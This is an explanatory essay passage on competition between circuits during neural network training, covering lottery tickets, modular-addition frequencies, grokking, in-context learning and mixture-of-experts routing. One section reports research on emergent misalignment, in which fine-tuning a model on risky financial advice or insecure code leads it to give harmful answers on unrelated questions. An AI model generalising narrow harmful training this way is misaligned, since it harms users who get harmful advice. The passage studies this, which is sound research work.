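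The inputs pass through a matrix C₀, which mixes them, and then through a hidden layer with weights W₁. Most of the main examples used 16 or 32 hidden neurons. The weights in W₁ look disorderly, but the product C₁ = W₁C₀, which gives each neuron's response to each original variable, contains clear patterns after training. A neuron that counts as evidence for "true" often has four positive values for the variables in a clause, so it responds most strongly when all four are on. A neuron that counts as evidence against "true" often has one positive value and three negative ones.

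Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns *codes*, and each pairing of a neuron with a clause a *location*. With 32 neurons and 16 clauses, a code could form at any of 512 locations. A location's distance from having a code is the number of its values that have the wrong sign or are too small to count.

The researchers tracked the locations while the full network trained normally. Among those that the later pruning mask supported, the ones that became codes had usually started closer to a code than the ones that failed. But many other locations also started close and failed. These failures were concentrated in neurons that already had many nearly complete codes for other clauses. A few codes also formed at locations that had not looked promising early on, so training did more than select from a fixed set of early candidates.

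A neuron adds all its inputs together, so codes for different clauses can interfere when they crowd into the same neuron. They therefore compete for room in the neuron as well as for the residual. So far, the evidence for competition over room is mainly a correlation between crowding and failure. A stronger test would remove some codes from a crowded neuron early in training and check whether the neighbouring codes survive.

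Bebchuk and Shavit then compared tickets with random masks in networks of 32 neurons. Both kinds of mask kept half of the 512 first-layer weights:

| | Random mask | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| All locations at most one sign from a code before training | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| Locations that later became codes, at most one sign away before training | 54.6% | 69.3% |
| Codes of the full network recovered at the same location | 20.0% | 52.8% |
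| Accuracy after training | 73.6% | 76.7% |

The full network reached 77.1%. At the start, the ticket had more almost-complete codes than the random mask in places where codes would later form, but not more overall.

Pruning also changed the codes. Each weight in W₁ affects a neuron's response to many variables, so removing some weights alters the whole pattern. In one run, applying the mask to the starting weights produced many new codes and 85.6% accuracy before any retraining. Retraining raised accuracy to 96.3%. This fits Zhou and colleagues' idea that masking is a form of training, and it means that the ticket was not already a finished circuit in the original network.

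Retraining sometimes rebuilt a clause's code on a different neuron. In the same run, a neuron that would have ended up with four codes lost one of them, and a code for the same clause formed on a less crowded neuron. Both neurons were learning from the same data, so the code need not have been copied from one to the other. Across many runs, a clause's code reappeared somewhere in the network more often than it reappeared on its original neuron.

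For this reason, Bebchuk and Shavit define a ticket as a set of locations that are near useful codes and can develop together. The mask is only a "witness", one of possibly several sparse subnetworks that realise that set. Two further results support this distinction between ticket and mask. A mask lost some of its advantage when the researchers gave the remaining connections new random weights. And masks chosen by distance from a code sometimes gave better accuracy than masks chosen by starting weight size, even when the distance-based masks shared fewer connections with the mask from the fully trained network.

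If this is right, the subnetwork is a poor candidate for the unit that training selects. Several subnetworks can preserve the same ticket, and a subnetwork can lose its value when its starting weights change. An individual code is a better candidate, because its survival seems to depend both on what it computes and on its neighbours. Selection among codes would then be a case of differential retention. But we can't predict whether a code will survive by looking at it alone, because a location that is promising on one neuron may fail on a more crowded one.

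Bebchuk and Shavit limit their conclusions to small networks that compute logical formulas. They expect the broader pattern to appear in other networks, but not the same codes. The choice of candidates mattered less as their networks grew. With 256 neurons, several different rules for choosing the mask all led to nearly perfect accuracy, even though the number of clauses had grown in proportion.

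## Which of several equally good circuits wins?

When several solutions to a task are equally good, their quality can't explain which one a network ends up using. Modular addition is a convenient task for studying what determines the outcome, because researchers can list the possible solutions before training begins.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. With the seven numbers 0 to 6, 3 + 5 = 1, because the count starts again after 6. One way to compute this is to space the numbers evenly around a circle and add their angles. Each number t sits t/7 of a turn from 0, so 3 and 5 are at 3/7 and 5/7. These add up to 8/7, which is a full turn plus 1/7, the position of 1.

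The numbers can also go round the circle in a different order. A circle of *frequency* k puts the number t at kt/7 of a turn. With frequency 2, the number 3 is at 6/7 and 5 is at 10/7, which is the same place as 3/7. Adding 6/7 and 3/7 gives 9/7, which is the same place as 2/7, and the number there is again 1. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 are mirror images of 3, 2 and 1, so there are three different circles. Any odd prime p gives (p − 1)/2 of them.

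These circles are all equally good. Frequency 2 is frequency 1 with every number t renamed 2t, and this renaming keeps every sum correct. At most, a random choice of training examples might slightly favour one frequency.

### A few survivors out of 29

Ding and colleagues tested their ecological hypothesis with p = 59, which gives 29 frequencies. Their network represents each of the 59 inputs with an *embedding*, a list of 128 adjustable numbers. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons each then turn a pair of embeddings into a score for every possible answer. They trained the network on 80% of the input pairs for 30,000 steps, with strong weight decay.

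Any table of numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, so even a random embedding contains some of each frequency. The researchers called the squared strength of a frequency its *signal*. All 29 signals started out roughly similar, but during training all but three to five shrank almost to zero.

The candidates were present from the start. When each embedding has at least as many entries as there are inputs, some weighted sums of its entries will almost always give a perfect circle of any chosen frequency. Networks with frozen random embeddings also did sharply better on unseen pairs once the embeddings passed this size.

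Ding and colleagues tested which frequencies survive by training 50 networks from each of 10 random embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training pairs. A frequency's survival rate had a linear correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened one frequency's initial signal in the embedding and trained as usual. A frequency that started much stronger than the rest survived nearly every time, while one that started much weaker rarely did. This is much better evidence than the correlation because it shows that the initial signal affects survival.

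The evidence was inconclusive on whether starting closer to forming a perfect circle helped a frequency win.

The second measure of fitness was the initial gradient, meaning how much a frequency's signal changed over the first few steps. Weight decay made all the signals shrink at first, but frequencies whose signals shrank less were more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used signal and gradient at step 4 separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. However, if 24 to 26 of the 29 frequencies die, always guessing "dead" would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence that signal and gradient predict survival, unless the classifier's data contained equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

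More frequencies survived in larger embeddings, which the researchers compared to ecosystems with more resources. Weight decay acted like scarcity, and the number of survivors gradually fell as it increased. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived, but the network failed on unseen pairs.

The comparison with ecology worked less well when they tried to write down equations for how the signals change. They began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. These contain products of population sizes, since the number of prey eaten depends on how often the two species meet. With 29 frequencies, the equation for each one has 435 such products. It fitted the data closely, but the errors piled up when the researchers used it to calculate a whole training run. A simpler equation without the products worked better:

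dxᵢ/dt = sum over j of (cᵢⱼ × xⱼ) + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i, cᵢⱼ is the effect of frequency j on it, and bᵢ is a constant. Most of the coefficients could be zero without spoiling the fit. Of the rest, some were positive and some negative, which the researchers interpreted as cooperation and competition.

The products are a large part of what makes the original equations ecological. In the simpler version, the effect of one frequency on another doesn't depend on how much of the second there is. The coefficients also come from fitting the first 1,000 steps of existing runs, so they describe those runs and don't predict new ones.

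### Survivors that need one another

A surviving frequency does not do well alone, unlike a rival species, which presumably would with the whole habitat to itself. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from the embedding, the network could not do the task. Its loss was still high with two frequencies and nearly zero with three.

The way these networks score their answers helps to explain this. According to earlier work that *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises, the score of a possible answer c is roughly

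score(c) = sum over the frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer. With p = 59 and only frequency 1, the numbers on either side of the correct answer score 0.994, less than 0.006 below it. If the network also uses frequency 8, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer about 1.68, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually further apart on the other. A network could also widen a small gap by making its weights larger, but weight decay penalizes large weights.

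A single circle is enough in principle, but none of the researchers' experiments produced a network that settled on one by itself. In one experiment, they set every frequency in the starting embedding to zero except the one that had ended up strongest in an earlier run. Training brought other frequencies back, and the network finished with four.

When Ding and colleagues kept only the two frequencies that had ended up strongest, the network needed no others, reached a loss of about one ten-millionth, and got to a low loss sooner than the original network. When they kept two random frequencies instead, the network had difficulty learning and ended with at least three. They concluded that which frequencies survive is not arbitrary. But the experiment doesn't show whether the first pair did better because each frequency was strong or because the two worked well together.

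The revivals are a problem for the comparison with natural selection, because the replicator equation never brings back a type whose share is zero. In the network, the gradient can add a frequency that is absent from the embedding, so extinction need not be permanent. The simpler equation also allows for this, since bᵢ or another frequency's signal can raise xᵢ from zero.

### One winner in each neuron

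In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in more detail how a frequency wins. They used p = 23, which gives 11 frequencies, and a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and no embedding. Each neuron has its own input weight for each of the 23 numbers and its own output weight for each of the 23 answers. They mainly trained on all the pairs, leaving none unseen.

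Each neuron's input and output weights start as random mixtures of all 11 frequencies. By the end of training, both are almost pure waves of the same frequency. The frequencies therefore compete separately inside every neuron.

Besides its strength, a wave has a *phase*, which is how far it is shifted. The theory assumes that each neuron squares the sum of its two inputs. If the input wave has phase φ, squaring produces a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. For the neuron to favour the correct answer, its output wave must also have phase 2φ. The *misalignment* D is the difference between 2φ and the output wave's phase.

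Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's input and output weights. While all the weights are small,

dα/dt ≈ 2p × α × β × cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p × α² × cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p × (4β + α²/β) × sin D

He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the brackets of the third equation, but their separate equations for the two phases imply a plus. Under the first two equations, a frequency grows when its two waves are well aligned and shrinks when they are more than 90 degrees out of line. Under the third, the waves turn toward alignment, faster when they are stronger. Because the neuron's output is a product of three weights (two input and one output), one frequency's lead over equally useful ones also widens, as in the earlier three-weight example.

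Suppose three frequencies in a neuron start at the same strength, one perfectly aligned, one 60 degrees out and one 120 degrees out. Solving the equations shows that when the aligned frequency's output wave has grown 100-fold, the second frequency's wave has grown about 9-fold. The third frequency's wave shrinks at first, then recovers, but has not quite doubled by then.

He and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Corollary 6.1. If all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal strength, then with high probability the winner is

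k* = the frequency k with the smallest initial misalignment

where misalignment is measured the shorter way round the circle. The time it takes the winner to dominate is roughly proportional to log(p)/(p × starting strength), so it takes longer when the weights start smaller.

In practice, frequencies start with different strengths, and the same equations imply that these differences matter a great deal. Doubling both α and β at the start halves the time a frequency takes to develop. A frequency that starts twice as strong but 120 degrees out of line would therefore beat a perfectly aligned one. In simulations, He and colleagues found that the winner typically combined a fairly large initial strength with a small misalignment.

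They describe the frequencies as competing, but each frequency's equations contain only its own α, β and D. Removing the leading frequency at this stage would not speed up the others, so this is unequal growth. The frequencies can affect one another only later, when the network's output is large enough to reduce the remaining error. In runs with weight decay, the leading frequency in each neuron continued to grow while decay removed the others. Differential retention fits this later stage better than the early one, but the equations don't cover the later stage.

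### Why a few frequencies survived in one study and all of them in another

Each neuron ended up with one frequency, but all 11 were still present across the 512 neurons. Chance alone can explain this diversity, without the separate niches that might explain it among species in ecology. If every frequency is equally likely to win in any given neuron, the probability that a particular one wins in none of the 512 is less than one in 10²¹. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern in a more general version of the task, with one surviving frequency per neuron and nearly equal numbers of neurons for each frequency.

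Having more frequencies also lowers the loss. He and colleagues built networks by hand from 128 neurons of fixed strength and varied only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and practically zero with eight or more. But this advantage can't explain why trained networks contain all the frequencies, because the competition between frequencies in each neuron is settled before the network's output has much effect on the error.

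Only three to five frequencies survived in Ding and colleagues' networks, probably mainly because all the neurons in the first hidden layer read from the same embedding. A frequency that disappears from the embedding is lost to all of them, whereas in He and colleagues' network a frequency that loses in one neuron can win in another. The two studies also count survivors at different levels. In He and colleagues' network, a single frequency survives in each neuron, but 11 survive across the whole network.

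Weight decay probably contributes as well. Ding and colleagues' settings shrink every weight by 0.5% per step. In the runs where He and colleagues used weight decay, their setting was nominally stronger, but the shrinkage also depends on the learning rate. If they kept their usual learning rate, the weights shrank by only about 0.02% per step.

Good solutions can also differ widely in how many frequencies survive. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable gap between right and wrong answers grows only like the logarithm of p. For p = 59, the natural logarithm is about 4, close to the number Ding and colleagues observed, although the theorem doesn't fix the exact number. The largest possible gap requires all the frequencies, but a solution can also use just one.

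The learning rule can also change how many frequencies survive. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares ordinary training with a modified learning rule called credit equalisation on the same task, using p = 31 and five runs of each. Under both rules, removing the strongest frequencies hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, but networks trained with the modified rule relied on more frequencies.

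### When the data decide the order

In both main studies, the inputs give no frequency an advantage. Kunin and colleagues changed this to test Alternating Gradient Flows, their theory of how dormant neurons become active. They represented each number by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern, and the network had to output the copy that represented the sum. Learning a frequency reduces the loss more if the pattern contains more of that frequency.

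The theory predicts that a network with very small starting weights learns the frequencies one at a time, from strongest to weakest in the pattern. In one example, p was 20 and the pattern contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. Learning each frequency lowers the loss by its squared strength divided by p, so the loss should fall from about 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and then to zero. A network of 18 neurons learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and its training loss closely followed the theory's curve.

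The gaps between the steps depend strongly on the pattern, because a neuron's maximum utility is proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength. Halving the strength cuts that maximum to an eighth.

Here, the winning frequency is only the one the network learns first. Learning it doesn't change the utility of the others, so the network learns them in turn as long as enough neurons are available.

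Marchetti and colleagues extended the prediction to other operations, such as combining the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The building blocks are then not always single waves, and some need small matrices. Even when the inputs favour none of them, the theory predicts that the simpler ones are learned first. If the network combines two operations, the score that sets the order is about 1.4 times higher for a block that needs only single numbers than for an otherwise similar one that needs 2 × 2 matrices, and with five operations it is 4 times higher.

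For ordinary modular addition, with a separate input for each number and p an odd prime, all the frequencies have the same score. The theory therefore doesn't predict an order among them, and the starting weights have to break the tie.

### Is fitness more than a head start?

Initial signal is an odd measure of fitness. A frequency isn't better at addition because it starts with a larger signal, just as a type of finch isn't fitter because there are more of them. Among equally good circuits, the result looks more like what ecologists call a priority effect, where the species that arrives first keeps the site.

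The initial gradient is closer to fitness because it partly reflects the loss's effect on a frequency, but it also includes the effect of weight decay. Misalignment is closer still. It determines which of two equally strong frequencies grows faster, and it does so because of what the neuron computes, since a well-aligned neuron favours the correct answer. But training gradually aligns the losing frequencies too, so the winner's better alignment is only an initial advantage.

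Only Kunin and colleagues' patterns give one frequency a lasting advantage, because that frequency accounts for more of the target. Theirs is also the clearest prediction made before training, since the pattern alone determines the order in which frequencies are learned. Ding and colleagues can estimate a frequency's chances from the starting embedding, and their intervention confirms that the estimate reflects a cause. The rule from He and colleagues is more specific because it predicts one winner for each neuron from that neuron's starting weights. The most direct test of this rule would be to count how many of the 512 neurons it predicts correctly when the starting strengths differ.

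All of these predictions also rely on knowing the candidates in advance. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that He and colleagues' analysis breaks the weights down into frequencies from the start, and so assumes that frequencies are the right units. That frequencies can solve modular addition doesn't mean training has to find them. The paper instead tries to derive the frequencies from the training data by working out which terms dominate the gradient. The same problem would be harder to avoid in a language model, where nobody has a list of the possible circuits for most tasks.

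## What happens when a memorising circuit and a general one coexist?

The frequencies that compete in modular addition can each give the right answer for every pair of numbers. Other circuits agree on the training examples but differ on new ones, such as a circuit that stores the training answers one by one and another that works them out by a general rule. A network can contain both, and its training accuracy doesn't show which one it relies on.

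### Accuracy that arrives late

Some networks seem to rely first on a memorising circuit and later on a general one. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks learning arithmetic tasks could reach perfect accuracy on their training examples while doing badly on unseen ones. Much later in training, accuracy on the unseen examples rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. It is puzzling because a network that already gets every training example right seems to have nothing left to learn from them.

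In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for the two circuits inside such a network. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer was always the product of the same three. The network had to learn which of the 9,880 possible sets of three was the right one from 1,000 examples. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, and the researchers trained it five times with weight decay.

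To find the neurons that controlled the output, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights and kept the smallest group that left every prediction unchanged. This group shrank by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped, ending with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. On average, the weights of these neurons were about as large as those of the others until shortly before the jump, when they began to grow rapidly. The weights of the neurons most active during memorisation grew slightly, and then those neurons died out.

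The final sizes suggest what the small subnetwork computes. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight combinations, so eight neurons can detect one combination each. Merrill and colleagues also designed a solution with six neurons. A four-neuron solution exists, but none of the runs produced it.

Merrill and colleagues concluded that a dense and a sparse subnetwork had competed. Their evidence is mostly that one group of neurons grew as the other shrank. A more direct test would be to delete the growing neurons and see whether the others recover, as the brightness unit does in the six-weight network.

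"Memorising" only roughly describes the early circuit. In one test on modular addition, a transformer that had not yet grokked got some unseen sums right. Its accuracy matched the share of test pairs that appeared in the training set in reverse order, so it had apparently already learned that a + b equals b + a.

### The cheaper circuit

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason for the switch from the memorising circuit to the general one. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network's score for the correct answer rises, even when the network already answers correctly. Higher scores usually need larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces a high score with small weights, and argue that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit.

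Suppose each circuit has two layers, so the sum of its squared weights rises in proportion to the score it contributes. The general circuit uses 2 units of squared weight per point of score, and the memorising circuit uses 3. A score of 10 on the training examples takes 30 units from the memorising circuit alone, 25 if the two circuits contribute equally, and 20 from the general circuit alone. The training error is the same in all three cases, but weight decay can still change the network, because each point of score that moves to the general circuit reduces the total squared weight by 1 unit.

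The more efficient circuit need not take over completely. If each circuit had a single layer, its weight penalty would rise with the square of its output, and the total penalty for an output of 10 would be lowest if the general circuit supplied 6 and the memorising one 4. Varma and colleagues' simplified model also allows either a complete takeover or a split, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights.

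The general circuit replaces the memorising one because it is more efficient, but this happens late only if it is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where each circuit was a fixed table of answers and only its strength was trained. The strength was a product of two weights, so a smaller starting value made a circuit grow more slowly. When the general circuit was efficient but slow, the simulation showed grokking. When it was less efficient than the memorising circuit, it never grew. When both circuits learned at the same speed, test performance improved from the start.

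The theory also predicts a *critical dataset size* below which memorising takes less weight than generalising. A memorising circuit needs more weight as the dataset grows because it must store each additional example, while a general circuit needs no more because it already gives the right answer for new examples. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it shouldn't change the critical size.

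Varma and colleagues first used separate networks to measure how much weight each circuit needs to produce a given score. The networks were one-layer transformers, and the task was addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random answers. To get the general circuit, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the output's strength came from the waves that solve modular addition. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed more weight for the same score and the general ones did not. Individual runs varied a lot, though, and some memorising circuits needed less weight than some general ones.

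They then reversed grokking, an effect they named *ungrokking*. After training a network on the full dataset, they continued training it on only a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero. This threshold was almost the same whatever the strength of weight decay.

The evidence for a mixture of the two circuits was weaker. Under the theory, a network whose training set was near the critical size could settle at middling test accuracy but need not. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, and at least six ended this way, one with 83% test accuracy. They suspected that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

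### Why this is more than relabelling

Crick's charge of triviality doesn't apply here, because "the general circuit was fitter" doesn't just mean that it ended up larger. Varma and colleagues measured efficiency in networks that contained only one kind of circuit, and used it to explain what happens when a network contains both. Comparing the circuits' efficiency also led them to predict ungrokking before they observed it.

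The theory implied that forgetting would set in abruptly and that the strength of weight decay would not affect how much the network forgot. Such specific predictions would not follow from a general tendency to forget. Networks often lose an old skill when they train on new examples, but this experiment only removed examples.

This is good evidence for differential retention, since each circuit reduces the error that keeps the other from decaying. But the prediction is only about which kind of circuit will dominate. The memorising circuit that took over during ungrokking was presumably a new one, fitted to the remaining examples, rather than one that had persisted from earlier training.

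The main gap in the theory is that grokking can occur without weight decay, although it takes longer. Varma and colleagues guess that gradient descent has some other tendency that favours the general circuit in the same way. They also do not explain why general circuits take longer to develop.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The claim about speed now has more direct support. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) timed memorisation and generalisation separately in small transformers that learned modular division. They measured memorisation time as how long a network took to fit random answers containing the same amount of information as the real training set, and generalisation time as how long a network took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems.

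Larger networks memorised much faster. According to Song and Ye's fitted formula, a network takes about 37 passes to memorise a dataset that fills a tenth of its storage capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise one that fills half. Smaller networks generalised faster than they memorised, and did so without delay even when they had room to memorise everything. The network size at which grokking began correlated with the size at which memorisation became faster than generalisation, with a consistent gap between the two.

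Song and Ye extended these trends and predicted that no network of any size would reliably grok for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, no network size they tested showed a delay in all ten runs. This supports the idea of a race but is less informative about displacement, because their two measurements don't separate the effect of one process on the other.

The outcome can depend on the learning rate as well as the size of the dataset. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes networks trained on 20% of the possible sums in addition modulo 127. With learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, training found the general solution, but with 0.005 it found one that did not generalise. In the paper's theory, the data determine which solutions training can settle into. Near the boundary between memorising and generalising, both kinds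 may be available, so the learning rate can affect which one the network reaches.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) ranks the solutions by a different measure, the local learning coefficient, which is lower where the network can change in more ways without raising the loss much. In the Bayesian theory the paper uses, solutions with a lower coefficient are more probable and should generalise better, and grokking is a move from a memorising solution to a general one with a lower coefficient. This preference might help to explain grokking without weight decay. But the theory compares settings of the whole network rather than circuits within it, and the timing of the move still depends on the optimiser.

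Newer work also makes the shrinking subnetwork in Merrill and colleagues' experiment look less conclusive. *MINAR* (2026) examines a network trained to run the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm. The network generalised after about 1,000 passes, using a circuit much larger than its final one. The final circuit's parts could not generalise alone until about pass 3,000. The extra parts had been necessary at first, so a penalty on the weights was trimming a general circuit rather than removing a competing memorising one.

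A general circuit doesn't have to be small. *Grokking Can Be Steered* spread the outgoing weights of an already learned circuit across more neurons without changing test accuracy. It also compared eight optimisers and found that only one, which rescales each neuron's updates separately, produced a widely distributed circuit. The sparse circuits in earlier studies may therefore be partly a result of the usual training methods.

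He and colleagues describe grokking on modular addition as a mixture of replacement and refinement. In their account, a disturbed version of the race among frequencies already takes place during memorisation, so the memorising network contains some of the general solution. Weight decay then removes leftover noise and sharpens the frequencies in two further stages.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about transformers that combine facts. To answer when Barack's wife was born, a network must work out that his wife is Michelle and then recall her date of birth. The researchers could read the intermediate person from the middle layers both in networks that grokked over a million training steps and in networks that learned within 300,000 steps because they saw more combined questions.

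They concluded that the network forms this route early for facts it has practised combining, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it. They also found a network whose accuracy rose late, as in grokking, although it did not use the intermediate person to reach its answers. An accuracy curve alone therefore can't show that one circuit replaced another. All these networks reused the same weights in every layer, so the result may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

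### In-context learning that appears and fades

Transformers can also learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. In some training runs this ability appears and later fades as the network comes to rely on knowledge stored in its weights. Varma and colleagues suggested that efficiency might explain this fading too, because an earlier experiment had found that in-context learning stayed strong when the network was trained with weight decay.

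Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a more complicated relationship between memorising labels and copying them from the context. They trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. Its input was two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image to label. One of the first two images always showed the same character as the third. Each of the 12,800 characters had a fixed label, so the network could either copy the label from the matching example or use the one it had memorised.

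The researchers swapped the two labels in the input to see which strategy was stronger. Early in training the network gave the swapped label, and later it gave the label it had learned. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

In the later strategy, the network had learned which label went with the third image, but it still had to find that label in the input and copy it. When the correct label was missing from the input, the network did barely better than chance. Singh and colleagues call this strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*. "Constrained memory" is a shorthand for it.

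Both strategies use second-layer heads to copy a label to the output. For in-context learning, the first layer links each label to the image just before it, so the second layer can find the label of the matching image. When constrained memory takes over, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead.

Experiments that combined layers from different stages of training confirmed this. Putting the final second layer into earlier networks, taken from after an initial plateau, hardly changed their behaviour. Freezing the first layer, however, prevented the switch from one strategy to the other.

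The strategies also help each other form. When the researchers changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning could work, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had come to use constrained memory. Because that layer might have retained something from its own earlier period of in-context learning, the researchers repeated the test with layers from a network trained only on data that in-context learning could not solve. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

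Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition *coopetition*. They describe it with a small model in which gradient descent minimises

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|²

E₁, the error of in-context learning, depends on three lists of weights, a, b and c. E₂, the error of constrained memory, depends on d, b and c. The shared lists, b and c, represent the second layer. Constrained memory takes longer to learn because d is longer than a. When μ is above zero, the loss can reach zero only if constrained memory is perfected, and the last term then pushes a back toward zero.

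The researchers put the competition into this last term by hand, so the model can't explain why the first layer doesn't support both strategies at once. But the model predicts that if μ were zero, the strategy that forms first would remain, which suggested a way to preserve in-context learning. The researchers tried to make in-context learning as good as constrained memory by using exactly the same image for the matching example and the third image. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a network with 12 layers.

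A new strategy can thus reuse many parts of the one it replaces. The second-layer heads kept almost the same function throughout, so their persistence did not depend on which strategy became dominant.

### A core that both solutions share

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tested whether subnetworks compete in BERT, an early language model, and found evidence against it. They fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Answering yes when the sentences share many words often works, but it fails for "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early, while accuracy on several kinds of misleading pairs began to rise much later, as in grokking.

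If one subnetwork had displaced another, the two should have shared few parts. The number of parts needed to match the full network should also have fallen as BERT began to generalise, as that number did in Merrill and colleagues' experiment.

Bhaskar and colleagues searched for subnetworks by removing half of BERT's components, mainly attention heads, in 12 separate runs. All 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 percentage points of the full network on ordinary pairs. On one type of misleading pair, their accuracy ranged from 4% to 50%. When the researchers removed 70% of the components, the subnetworks still got about 75% of ordinary pairs right but almost completely failed on the misleading ones.

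BERT therefore contained subnetworks that generalised differently, but nine attention heads appeared in all of them, far more than expected by chance. The same nine were already in the subnetworks found just before BERT began to generalise. As it generalised, the number of parts needed to match its performance on misleading pairs rose.

Four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences, which is what the shortcut requires. Removing one of the nine reduced accuracy on pairs with the subject and object swapped from 86.7% to 45.4%. Removing that head and two others reduced it to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by only about 3 points. If these heads belonged to a rival circuit, removing them should have raised accuracy on misleading pairs or left it unchanged. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that BERT first relies on a core of simple features and then generalises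 by adding heads that use the core's output.

This fits growth from a shared core better than competition between separate circuits. Some competition may remain, though, because removing another of the nine heads raised accuracy on a different type of misleading pair from 33% to 41%. The method also removed whole heads, so it could not rule out competition between features within a head. BERT may have acquired the core in pretraining, before it was fine-tuned. The researchers found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other language models, but warned that much larger models might generalise differently.

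### Why narrow training can have broad effects

A large language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one area, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, may then give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*. It raises a similar question about why training often leads to the broader solution, when a model trained on risky financial advice could in principle have learned to give bad advice only about finance.

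*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. If efficiency here also means fitting the training data with smaller weights, Varma and colleagues' explanation would carry over almost directly. It would also show that the more efficient circuit need not be the one people want, since the general solution here gives harmful answers to new questions, whereas the general rule in modular addition gives correct ones.

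Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They found no meaningful case in which one run produced a model that fitted this data at least as well as another run's model but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. In most comparisons, answers elsewhere became more harmful as the model fitted its training data better. But they varied only the schedule, and only for one model and dataset, so a narrower solution could still exist.

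Some of their other results suggest an explanation that doesn't involve two rival circuits. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations in similar ways for the training questions and for unrelated ones. The changes tended to be more alike when the activations already overlapped before fine-tuning. This could happen if both kinds of question use the same internal features, so training on one also changes the model's response to the other. To show that a general circuit won a competition, researchers would need to find a narrow circuit early in fine-tuning and test whether it grows when they suppress the general one.

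## When does a component's success feed its own further growth?

Success can feed further growth in at least three ways. A part of a network that is a product of several weights grows faster as it gets larger, until no residual error is left or weight decay balances the growth. In some networks, a successful part receives more training examples, and so more chances to improve. In reinforcement learning, a successful part can cause the behaviour that earns the next reward.

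When a part grows faster only because it is already larger, every part still learns from the same examples. When success also brings more examples or rewards, the leading part changes what the network learns from, and its early lead can be harder to undo.

### Experts that attract more examples

Many large language models use a *mixture of experts*. Instead of one large block of neurons, a layer has several smaller subnetworks, called experts, and a *router* that decides which of them handle each token (a word or part of a word). The router gives every expert a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

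probability of expert i = exp(score of i) / sum over all experts j of exp(score of j)

Usually only the few experts with the highest probabilities run, so the network can have many more weights without doing much more computation for each token.

According to *RouterInterp* (2026), which cites Shazeer and colleagues (2017), mixture-of-experts networks tend to collapse to using only a few experts unless someone intervenes, and the other experts remain undertrained.

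The collapse can start by chance. *Robust Experts* (2025) explains that random starting weights and random batches of data give the experts different scores before the first training step. The experts with high scores train more, which makes them better, so the router favours them more. An expert whose scores are too low on every input receives no gradient, and engineers call it a dying expert.

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied the loop in a simplified layer where all the experts run and the layer averages their outputs, weighted by their probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of expert i, then

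push on expert i's output = pᵢ × residual

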